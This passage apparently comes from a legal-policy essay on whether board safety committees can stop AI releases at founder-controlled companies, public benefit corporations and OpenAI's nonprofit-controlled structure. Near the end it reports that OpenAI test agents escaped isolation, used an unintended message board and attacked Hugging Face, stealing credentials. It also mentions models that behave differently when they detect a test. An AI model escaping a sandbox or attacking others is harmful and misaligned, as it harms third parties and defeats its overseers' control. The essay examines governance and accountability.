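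The same policy could cause trouble for a safety body if the example company lists first and later adopts the model clause, under which a charity with one Class S share elects three of the seven directors. NYSE generally expects an investor's board seats to be roughly proportional to its stake in the company, and the charity would have almost no stake.

NYSE has made exceptions. In 1996, an investor planned to put $45 million into a struggling company for about 38% of the votes and wanted to elect a majority of the board for five years. NYSE agreed because the company urgently needed the money, no one else had made an offer, and two-thirds of the existing directors would lose their seats, so they weren't protecting themselves. It also let a different investor choose four of a company's seven directors, although the investor might provide only 32% of the capital.

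A safety share has no comparable financial benefit. The company could argue that the share would win customers' trust or satisfy regulators, and that it doesn't entrench anyone in management. It could also point out that public shareholders lose very little, since the founder already elects all seven directors. NYSE used similar reasoning in 2010, when it allowed a share exchange at a company whose controller had 76% of the votes because the other shareholders' votes had limited effect anyway.

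The exchanges would probably allow a safety share that shareholders had approved, but these NYSE rulings concern financing and control, not public safety, and Nasdaq makes its own decisions. A company that wants such a share should create it before listing or, if it has already listed, ask the exchange first.

### What the company has to tell investors

Disclosure rules can make it harder for a founder to override a safety committee quietly, but they don't prevent the override. A listed American company must report certain events to the SEC on a public form, the 8-K, usually within four business days. How much the company must disclose depends on how the founder overrides the committee.

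| What happens | What the company must report promptly |
|---|---|
| A director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's policies or practices | The departure, the nature of the disagreement and any letter the director wrote about it |
| The founder removes a director without cause | The removal and its date, but not the reason |
| The founder changes the bylaws or certificate | The change and its date, unless the company has already disclosed it in a proxy statement |
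| The board moves existing directors on or off the safety committee | Usually nothing |
| The board repeals a resolution that created the veto | Usually nothing |

Safety directors who resign over a release give up their votes, but if they explain their reasons in a letter, the company has to publish it. A director who plans to stay could put the objections in writing early and ask for them to be included in the board's minutes. Those minutes are private, but a court could later order the company to produce them.

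The four-day deadline is also too long to prevent a release. The founder of the example company can remove the committee on Monday and release the model on Tuesday, but the report isn't due until Friday. Investors, employees and regulators may learn of the removal only after customers have started using the model.

Companies must describe their audit, pay and nominating committees in their annual filings, but no rule specifically requires them to name the members of a safety committee or publish its mandate. A company could therefore make the committee's veto meaningless without leaving an obvious public record. To prevent this, it could promise to announce any change to the committee's members or powers.

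### When a claim about a veto becomes fraud

A company that advertises its veto also risks liability under the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which prohibits knowingly or recklessly making false or misleading statements about something important to investors. A claim that the company "takes safety seriously" is usually too vague to violate the rule, but a statement that no model goes on sale without the committee's approval is specific enough that it could violate the rule if it is false.

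Suppose the example company makes that statement in its annual report in March. If the chief executive had already released a model in February over the committee's refusal, investors would have a strong case that the report was misleading. If the founder instead replaces the committee in June, the March statement was true when the company made it. But repeating the statement in August, after taking away the committee's power, would expose the company to a similar claim.

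The case is harder when a company accurately describes the veto but leaves out the founder's power to replace the committee. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, but half-truths can. Investors could argue that the company's description is a half-truth. The company would reply that it discloses the founder's voting control elsewhere in its filings. Most founder-controlled companies do, so the investors' claim would often fail.

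A warning can mislead if it describes something that has already happened as merely possible. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, over quarterly reports that said there had been no material changes to the risks it had already described, even though Google had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A company might face a similar claim if it warned investors that its founder "could" override the safety committee when the founder had already done so.

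The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, buyers can sue over an important false statement in the registration statement without proving the company meant to deceive them. AI companies preparing to list should be especially careful about how they describe their safety committees.

These lawsuits protect investors' money rather than the public. Shareholders generally need to show that they lost money when the truth came out. If the founder overrides the committee and the model succeeds, the share price may rise, leaving shareholders with no loss to claim. They might have a case later if the model causes an accident and the shares fall, but by then the veto has already failed. The SEC can act without waiting for investors to lose money, but it also has to learn that the statement was false.

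### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Three of the largest American AI developers are listed on Nasdaq and have founders with a great deal of voting power. SpaceX is one of the three because it bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026. No public document appears to give a board committee at any of these companies the power to stop a model.

| | Meta | Alphabet | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes | About 60% | A little over half, split between two people | 82.4% at listing |
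| State of incorporation | Delaware | Delaware | Texas |
| Controlled-company exemptions | Available | Probably not available | The company plans to use them |
| Main way to replace safety directors | Written consent | A shareholder meeting | Musk's Class B votes |
| Who decides on releases | Senior managers | Management, with internal safety councils | Management, as far as public documents show |

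Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls 60% of its votes, according to *Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public* (2026). He would have almost exactly 60% if each of his shares carried ten votes and every other share carried one. Meta has generally kept a majority of independent directors, although it could use the exemptions for controlled companies.

According to Meta's annual reports, shareholders can act by written consent as long as the high-vote class holds a majority of the votes. Zuckerberg could therefore replace a safety committee in a day, as the founder of the example company did. He wouldn't currently need to, because Meta's 2025 framework for advanced AI gives release decisions to senior managers. If Meta created a committee with a veto, the main effect would be that he'd have to overrule the committee openly.

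Meta set up a stronger kind of committee, an independent privacy committee of its board, because the US Federal Trade Commission required it in a 2019 settlement over users' privacy. The commission announced that an independent nominating committee would choose the members and that only a supermajority of the board could fire them. It said this would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over privacy decisions. The committee doesn't approve AI models, but it shows that Meta can operate with a committee whose members its founder doesn't freely choose.

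Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have a little over half of Alphabet's votes, roughly a quarter each. Nasdaq counts shareholders as a group only if they have publicly filed a notice that they are acting together. Page and Brin have reported their stakes separately, so Alphabet probably has to follow the ordinary rules on independent directors.

A committee veto would be harder to override at Alphabet than at Meta, because neither founder could remove the committee's members alone. If only one founder wanted a model released, he would need the support of other shareholders with about another quarter of all the votes. Even if both founders agreed, they would need a shareholder meeting, because Alphabet's certificate bars shareholders from acting by written consent.

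Alphabet currently has no board safety veto for its founders to override. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI laboratory, lists several internal councils that may review dangerous models. Managers sit on these councils, which Alphabet's executives can change. A board committee would be more independent of the people trying to launch the product.

Musk's position at SpaceX is much stronger. According to the company's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he was to hold 82.4% of the votes after it listed, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each. Class B shareholders alone elect a majority of the board, and they vote with the other shareholders on the remaining seats.

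This second layer protects Musk from losing control as SpaceX issues more shares. He could hold less than half of all the votes and still choose most of the directors, as long as he had a majority of the Class B votes.

Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive or chairman, according to the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" and noted that boards usually keep the formal power to remove a chief executive. The provision weakens ordinary oversight as well as any future veto, because directors who thought Musk was about to release a dangerous model couldn't fire him.

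If SpaceX created a safety committee, the committee's veto would last only as long as Musk tolerated it, unless he first agreed to put strong protections in the company's founding document. Committee members might still be able to delay a release for a few days or make the dispute public. Shareholders would have trouble helping them. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware rulings on controlling shareholders don't bind the courts that would hear most disputes about its governance. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that SpaceX's filing also requires arbitration for some shareholder disputes, and arbitration hearings are usually private. An arbitration clause wouldn't stop the SEC from suing over a false statement, but it could make it harder for investors to sue.

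Investors disagree about whether this much control is a problem. Some think Musk will make SpaceX more valuable if no one can interfere. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* (2026), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that even his most fervent admirers should worry about the lack of constraints on him. For a safety committee, the concern is that even a brilliant founder can misjudge a model's risks, and SpaceX's structure leaves almost no one able to overrule Musk if he does.

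The exchanges don't require a time limit on the extra votes, though one would help. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a June 2026 letter to SpaceX that its Class B votes have no time limit. The council wants unequal classes to become equal within seven years of listing unless each class votes to extend them (CII 2026). If the example company had such a limit, the founder's share of the votes would fall from 52.6% to 10% when it took effect, but seven years is a long time in AI development.

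In 2024 Musk wrote that he wanted about 25% of Tesla's votes, "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned", which is less power than he has at SpaceX. *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026) reports that the two companies' boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger. If SpaceX paid for Tesla with its one-vote shares, Musk could gain firm control of Tesla's robots and AI without Tesla issuing him super-voting stock. Nasdaq's voting rights policy might not prevent this, because the SEC rule behind it generally allowed companies to issue shares with fewer votes.

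## Does public benefit status give the veto legal force?

Anthropic and OpenAI, unlike Meta and Alphabet, are public benefit corporations (PBCs). These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public purpose. The status makes it safer for a committee to refuse a profitable model for the public's sake. But it doesn't create a veto or stop a founder from replacing the people who hold one, and a founder with a majority of the votes and the board's support can drop the status.

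### What ordinary directors owe the public

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may protect the public only as a way of benefiting shareholders. Laster (2024) explains this rule most fully in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that Meta's directors should run it for the benefit of diversified investors, because most investors own shares in many companies and lose if Meta earns more by harming the wider economy. He cited press reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram use to worse body image among teenage girls. He also noted that the board pointed to $5 billion of safety spending, while Meta spent $44 billion buying back its shares in 2021.

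Laster dismissed the case. Directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, and must try to maximize its long-term value. He took the harm to outsiders seriously but thought regulation was the right remedy, because companies that disliked a stricter Delaware law could incorporate in another state. He noted that directors still can't knowingly break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine.

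Suppose the example company's safety committee expects a model to earn $10 billion and cause $15 billion of harm. The company would bear only $1 billion of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. If the release is legal, it is worth $9 billion to shareholders, so the committee of an ordinary company should approve it. In practice the members have wide discretion to refuse, because courts usually defer to directors and the members could honestly estimate a much higher share of the harm for the company. But they would take a legal risk if they wrote in the minutes that the release would benefit shareholders and that they had refused it to protect other people.

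### Permission to refuse, but no obligation

Section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a public benefit corporation to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Reducing a harm counts as a benefit, so preventing AI accidents would qualify. Section 365(a) requires the board to balance that benefit with shareholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects.

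The committee could now count the whole $15 billion and refuse the model. But the statute doesn't assign weights to the different interests, so directors who considered the harm could still decide that the revenue, or the model's value to medical research, outweighed it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, which could support either decision. A certificate can be stricter. OpenAI's requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety.

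Laster describes another strict option, which is also open to ordinary companies. A certificate can limit the company's purpose to exclude some activities, and shareholders can ask a court to declare those activities void. If a clause excluded the release of unapproved models, directors would not have to balance competing interests when deciding whether to release one.

Under Section 365(b), PBC directors satisfy their duties whichever way they decide, as long as they are informed, have no conflict of interest and don't make a choice that no person of sound judgment would approve. Owning shares isn't a conflict by itself, so the law can protect a founder who sits on the board and votes for a release that will add $20 billion to his or her fortune. It probably wouldn't protect a founder who also owns a robotics company that will get the model cheaply.

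The requirement to be informed is probably the most useful part for a safety committee. If the founder replaced the committee, new members who approved the model without looking at the old members' test results could lose this protection, though they would probably keep it if they studied the results and disagreed.

### How well does the shield work?

Nearly two dozen Delaware public benefit corporations have gone public or plan to, according to Weil, but courts have said little about their directors' duties. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds “Revlon Duties” Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) describes *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, the first written decision on those duties in a change of control.

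The case concerned MPower Financing, which helps international students pay for their studies. It was short of cash in early 2025, and two of its lenders offered $20 million. The deal would also convert the company's debt to them into shares, raising their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%, according to *Delaware Chancery* (2026), a blog post for corporate lawyers. Other shareholders sued over the decision of the independent committee that reviewed the deal.

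Under *Revlon*, directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available. The Court of Chancery held in July 2026 that directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) have no such duty, because they must balance the price against other interests. Morrison Foerster (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case because the shareholders failed to overcome the protection that section 365(b) gives directors. The court also suggested that a modified form of enhanced scrutiny might apply to PBCs but, according to Reed Smith, didn't specify what that would involve.

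Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter to show why the status matters. He told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a forum for public debate, but that refusing such a high offer would have breached their duties. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, adds that directors of a public benefit corporation could have had to consider more than the price.

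The argument from public benefit status is stronger for selling a company than for releasing a model. Directors of ordinary corporations already have wide discretion over products, so the status may add only a little legal protection when directors refuse a release. It could still make them more candid about their reasons. A public benefit corporation's safety committee can record that it refused to release a model to protect hospitals from attack, without having to justify the decision as good for the share price.

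The same protection applies to directors who vote yes. MPower's committee won after approving a deal that other shareholders opposed, and directors who approved a dangerous model after reading the evidence would raise the same defense. If three directors want to block a model and four want to release it, all seven may be balancing lawfully. Which group wins depends on whether the certificate, a bylaw or a resolution gives the three a veto, not on the company's public benefit status.

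The balancing duty does not apply to the founder's votes as a shareholder either, because section 365 covers the board. If the founder removed the committee, other shareholders could argue that Laster's rule in *Sears Hometown* against harming the company should include harm to its public purpose. No Delaware court appears to have decided this question.

### Who checks the balance?

Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served its stated purpose and the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress and assesses the results. The example company could set an objective of running safety tests before every release, then truthfully report complete success even if the founder had released several models that failed them.

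Delaware lets each company decide whether its certificate or bylaws will require public reports and an outside evaluation. Many other states made both compulsory, according to Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020).

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will be when the public benefit is costly. She described a Silicon Valley bubble in which people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity" and might not ask the right questions about how to measure the benefit. She also wondered whether competition from Chinese models with fewer restrictions would lead American companies to loosen their own.

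A board could defend such a change as part of its balancing, arguing that if a less careful competitor is about to release a similar model, holding back may cost the company a great deal and protect few people. Sometimes this will be true, but a founder who only wants the revenue can make the same argument, and shareholders reading a report two years later would have trouble telling the difference.

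Gadinis is more hopeful about public scrutiny. He expects listed AI companies to disclose more because investors will ask more questions, and he thinks this could work as well as the formal governance rules. But he also identifies monitoring as Anthropic's weak point in *Berkeley Law professor* (Gadinis, 2026), noting that insiders at Enron and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX knew about the problems well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns investors that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, so even an honest board could wrongly report that a model was safe.

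An outside evaluator would help with both problems, especially if the certificate required one. If only a bylaw did, the founder could repeal it.

### Who can sue, and what could they win?

Under section 367, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Alone or together, they must own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million when that is less.

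| Value of the company | Stake needed if unlisted | Stake needed if listed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $100 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| $100 billion | $2 billion | $2 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $30 billion | $2 million |

At a listed company worth $1.5 trillion, the threshold is about 0.00013% of the shares, which twenty people holding $100,000 of stock each could meet together. Before the listing, they would have needed 15,000 times as much. The lower threshold now applies to Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026 (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

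Members of the public can't sue on this ground. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people merely because the company's conduct affects them or because they have an interest in its public purpose. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital, the hospital might sue for negligence, but it couldn't claim that the directors had balanced its interests badly. Buying $2 million of shares afterward probably wouldn't help, because shareholders who sue on a company's behalf generally must have owned shares at the time of the decision.

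Many shareholders who could sue would have little reason to, since stopping a profitable release could lower the value of their shares. A large index fund might be an exception because it also owns shares in banks, insurers and hospital companies that a dangerous model could harm, which is the conflict McRitchie described. At a PBC, the fund would only need to show that directors had failed to balance the interests in the statute, without having to persuade a court that they owe duties to diversified investors. A charity could also buy enough shares to sue, and would care less about losing money on them.

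Under the model clause, the charity that holds the single Class S share would also need to buy ordinary shares before it could bring a lawsuit about balancing. It could still sue over a release that the committee had not approved, because section 367 limits only balancing lawsuits.

Shareholders are unlikely to win damages from the directors. Delaware lets a certificate protect directors from paying damages unless they were disloyal, acted in bad faith or did something similarly serious. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith if the directors had no conflict of interest, unless the certificate provides otherwise. A company could add such a provision, though its directors might resist the risk.

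The remaining option is a court order, but shareholders would have to learn of the planned release, show that section 365(b) didn't protect the directors, and persuade a judge to act before the model went on sale. Even then, the judge might only tell the board to reconsider in light of the committee's evidence. The same directors could approve the model again a week later, and they would be better protected the second time.

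### How a founder can drop the status

Until July 2020, a PBC needed approval from two-thirds of its outstanding stock to remove or change its public purpose, or to merge into a company without the same purpose. Ordinary companies also needed two-thirds to become PBCs. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256* repealed these rules, and a majority is now enough in either direction (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). The change made PBC status easier to adopt, as the listed software company Veeva Systems did in 2021, but also removed the main obstacle to giving it up.

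Under the old rule, if the example company were a PBC, the founder would have needed votes from public shareholders to drop the status. Now the founder needs only a board willing to propose the change.

The founder could also change the company's stated purpose while keeping its public benefit status. If the certificate committed the company to advancing scientific research instead of preventing AI accidents, almost any powerful model would serve that purpose.

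A company's certificate of incorporation can restore the requirement for a two-thirds shareholder vote to drop public benefit status. But public shareholders might willingly supply the votes the controller lacks, because without that status directors would have to put shareholders' returns first. Requiring an outside body's consent would be a better safeguard.

The model clause protects only its own article, so the founder could leave the veto in place and drop the company's public benefit status with the votes of four directors and the founder's own shares. The committee could still refuse a model, but it would again have to justify the refusal in terms of the company's long-term value. The founder's allies could tell the committee's members that blocking a profitable release breached their duties. To prevent this, the clause should also require the Class S holder's consent to any change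 in the company's status or stated purpose.

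## Can a nonprofit parent hold the veto? The case of OpenAI

The model clause gave one special share to an outside charity, and its weakest point was that the founder might gain influence over the charity. OpenAI's structure gives a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, much more power. The foundation chooses every director of the company that makes ChatGPT. The committee that can stop a release belongs to the foundation, so the company's shareholders can't vote out the committee's members. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have to be willing to use the veto against a company they help run.

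### Who controls whom

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In October 2025 it turned the for-profit side into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then owned 26% of the company, Microsoft owned about 27%, and employees and other investors owned the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

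The Foundation controls the company through a separate class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Class N gives it the sole right to appoint directors and lets it replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a group of advocates who had fought the original plan, points to a clause in the company's certificate that also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. But the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, and the Foundation chooses the replacements.

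The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Under a memorandum between the nonprofit and the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require the company to reduce a model's risks, and it can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, can't be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.

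On safety and security, the company's directors have a stricter duty than the usual duty to balance competing interests. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation lets them consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most paid work) benefits all of humanity.

This rule excludes profit as a reason for a release, but a director who wants the profit can usually find another reason, such as medical research or competition from a less careful company. OpenAI also hasn't said publicly which decisions count as "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026) noted in a September assessment. A decision to shorten testing might count, or the company might treat it as ordinary scheduling.

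### Why a veto from above is harder to beat

In the example company, the controlling shareholder is the main threat to the committee, but at OpenAI the committee is part of the controlling shareholder, the Foundation. Suppose the chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to release a model and the company's whole board agrees. As directors of the company, they can't dissolve the committee or remove its members, because it belongs to the Foundation. If they release the model despite the committee's veto, the Foundation can replace them.

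The law also favors this arrangement. The committee's right to approve safety decisions rests on a contract between the company and its shareholder, the Foundation, and section 122(18) allows such contracts. If Microsoft or another investor claimed that the Foundation had harmed the company by blocking a profitable model, the investor would probably lose, although no court has decided such a case. The veto was part of the company's structure from the start, and the certificate requires directors to ignore shareholders' profits when deciding safety matters. Laster's reasoning in *Sears Hometown* also gives a controller the most freedom when it preserves the status quo.

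The difficulty is that someone has to control the nonprofit. It has no shareholders, so nobody can buy a majority of its votes, but outsiders can't vote out its directors either. The directors appear to fill their own vacancies. Altman has only one of the 11 seats, but his influence isn't limited to that vote. The nonprofit's board dismissed him in 2023 and took him back within days.

### What OpenAI promised two states

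State attorneys general supervise charities, which gave California and Delaware a say in the restructuring. In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business. After long negotiations, the nonprofit kept control, and in return neither state objected to the new structure. California's terms are in the signed memorandum of October 27, 2025. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) summarizes the conditions Delaware attached to its Statement of No Objection. The two sets of terms are nearly the same, except that only California made OpenAI promise to keep its headquarters in the state.

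The table shows how the main promises in California's memorandum could change.

| Promise | How it could change | Notice to California |
|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors | The Foundation agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights | 21 days before it agrees |
| The company has the same mission as the nonprofit | The Foundation approves a change to the certificate | 21 days before it agrees |
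| Directors consider only the mission on safety | The Foundation approves a change to the certificate | No clear notice period |
| The committee has a contractual right to approve safety decisions | The Foundation and the company amend the contract | A prompt copy, not necessarily in advance |
| The committee can halt releases | The Foundation's board changes the committee's authority | Advance notice, with no number of days |
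| The chair and one other Foundation director stay off the company's board | The Foundation and the attorney general amend the memorandum | California has to agree |

The company can't make any of these changes alone. It also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell most of its business, issue more Class N shares or, with an exception for some ordinary shares, create new stock that carries a vote on directors. The company can't dilute the Foundation's control the way CBS's directors tried to dilute the Redstones' control.

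The state's position is weaker because the memorandum gives it advance notice of the most important changes but no right to refuse them. The memorandum even lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. California could still argue that a change broke the original promise. Both sides could cite the text on the power to halt releases. The committee "will continue to have" the power, but the next sentence requires notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which suggests that some changes are allowed.

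Still, 21 days may be long enough for California's attorney general to go to court. The period doesn't begin until the state has all the important facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Nonprofit directors would also have trouble defending a decision to give away control of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars for little in return.

The memorandum remains in force unless the Foundation and the attorney general both agree in writing to end it. A future attorney general who saw less need for it could agree to do so.

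### Who can sue

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes OpenAI's charter as saying that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Ordinary people can't sue to enforce that duty, but Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are everyone. California's attorney general can also take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

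An attorney general is a better enforcer than most of the candidates in the earlier sections. The office has its own lawyers, needs no minimum shareholding and earns nothing from a model's release. It can also challenge the committee. Not For Private Gain argues that the states could intervene if the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. At an ordinary company, no one can bring that case on the public's behalf.

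But the attorneys general have to find out first. The memorandum promises California quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff and two a year with the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee. It doesn't promise meetings with the safety committee, or a report each time that committee approves or refuses a model. Not For Private Gain proposed that the states require written records of the committee's reasoning at the time of each major decision. Without them, a court would have to reconstruct why the committee had approved a model.

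The memorandum also sets no penalties, and OpenAI Group isn't a party to it. If the company broke a promise, California would probably have to sue the Foundation for letting it happen. The state has mixed interests, since the memorandum opens by praising OpenAI for thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion of economic impact in California.

### Could the nonprofit's board switch the committee off?

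The committee's powers come from a written consent that the nonprofit's directors signed in September 2024. A written consent is a kind of board resolution, which is the weakest place to put a veto, and OpenAI hasn't published this one. Under Delaware's default voting rules, which also apply to nonprofits unless their certificates set different ones, six of the 11 directors are enough for a meeting, and four of those six can pass a resolution. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board.

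Abolishing the committee would break the promises to both states, but changing its members would be much easier. The memorandum requires only the chair to stay off the company's board, and it names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. The duty to warn California covers changes to the committee's authority but not its membership. The Foundation's board could therefore appoint a more agreeable chair and fill the other seats with company directors without changing any of the committee's written powers.

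Directors of the company may already hold a majority on the committee. When OpenAI announced the committee's powers in 2024, its members were Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. The last three now sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. If nobody has left, three of the five members are also directors of the company whose models they review.

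OpenAI says it made the boards overlap to avoid "fragmented governance". This reasoning has some merit, because directors who know the business can ask better questions, and a separate board could easily receive information late. The mission-only rule also applies to both boards, so a director's two legal duties should not conflict on safety.

Critics worry more about the directors' financial interests and loyalty. Before Christiano joined, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, by Not For Private Gain's count. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and D'Angelo's company is a major customer. David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY joined both boards in July (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Their banks are also OpenAI customers. The *OpenAI Report Card*, another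 critical assessment, adds that Altman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

The Foundation also profits from releases. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, a delay that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $2 billion. It also holds a warrant, a right to get more shares, that pays out if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the committee toward speed.

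The Foundation is wealthy, but as far as the public record shows, it hasn't yet hired the committee a staff of its own. The committee's members are part-time directors, and in September the nonprofit had no chief executive. Taylor testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company "ensures safety". That description is strange because the nonprofit's committee has the final say on safety.

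### The veto in use

The committee has used its power. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back.

The two delays partly answer Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. A company that expects to need approval may also prepare its case more carefully. But OpenAI hasn't said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Since management accepted both requests, the delays also don't show what would happen if management refused one.

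A harder test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's technical report, the models were taking internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got out through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face while trying to solve the tests. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model.

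The attack followed several missed warnings, which Not For Private Gain sets out:

- **May 12.** Agents began using an internal message board that nobody had intended them to have.
- **June 27.** Staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that it wasn't necessary to stop them.
- **July 4.** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.
- **Later in July.** About 700 agents took part in a weekend attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

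A veto over releases couldn't have prevented this, because nobody had asked to release the research model. But the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models and can require safety measures, so it could arguably have ordered the tests to stop. It isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June. A committee that meets to approve finished models can easily miss a danger that arises while engineers are still testing them.

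OpenAI replied that the safeguards on its public products would have caught the attack, and it had the committee oversee the investigation. In November it announced that it now monitored most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. It had also paused some training and testing. These changes are substantial, though they came after the attack.

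The committee soon had to decide whether OpenAI could release its next model, Astra, which the company had found to have "critical" hacking abilities, the most dangerous level in its safety framework. OpenAI had promised in the framework to set out safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but Not For Private Gain found that it hadn't done so. OpenAI released Astra in early September anyway. Sizov (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in Ukrainian, says the committee has the final say on such releases and that Kolter hadn't commented publicly on the recent incidents. The committee presumably approved Astra, and it may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't check them.

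Christiano's appointment might help, because he seems unlikely to approve everything. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated a 15% risk over three years of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to make the risk acceptable. His appointment also met the requirement for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, about six weeks before the deadline.

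Even a determined committee relies on the company's staff for evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In October, three former employees published a letter about their firings (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The fired employees had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the firings, the committee would find it hard to challenge the company if the people who knew most about a problem had left.

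### California goes to court

California opened a formal investigation in August 2026, served a subpoena in September and sued in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the Foundation and the company. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, and that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint predates any response from OpenAI in court.

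The state brought the case under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply to ordinary companies too, so California didn't have to rely on OpenAI's nonprofit structure to sue. They also let the state ask for civil penalties, which the memorandum doesn't provide. Other states can use similar laws, and 42 attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI in June over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*).

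The complaint also raises doubts about how much California has learned from the promised meetings. It alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the attorney general can't get a full list of incidents with a subpoena, quarterly meetings are unlikely to reveal much that the company wants to hide.

*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the models' behavior may overlook the managers who designed the tests. They may overlook the committee in the same way. A court would learn more about the veto by asking what committee members knew in June and what they did about it than by reading any published description of its powers.

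### What a stock market listing would change

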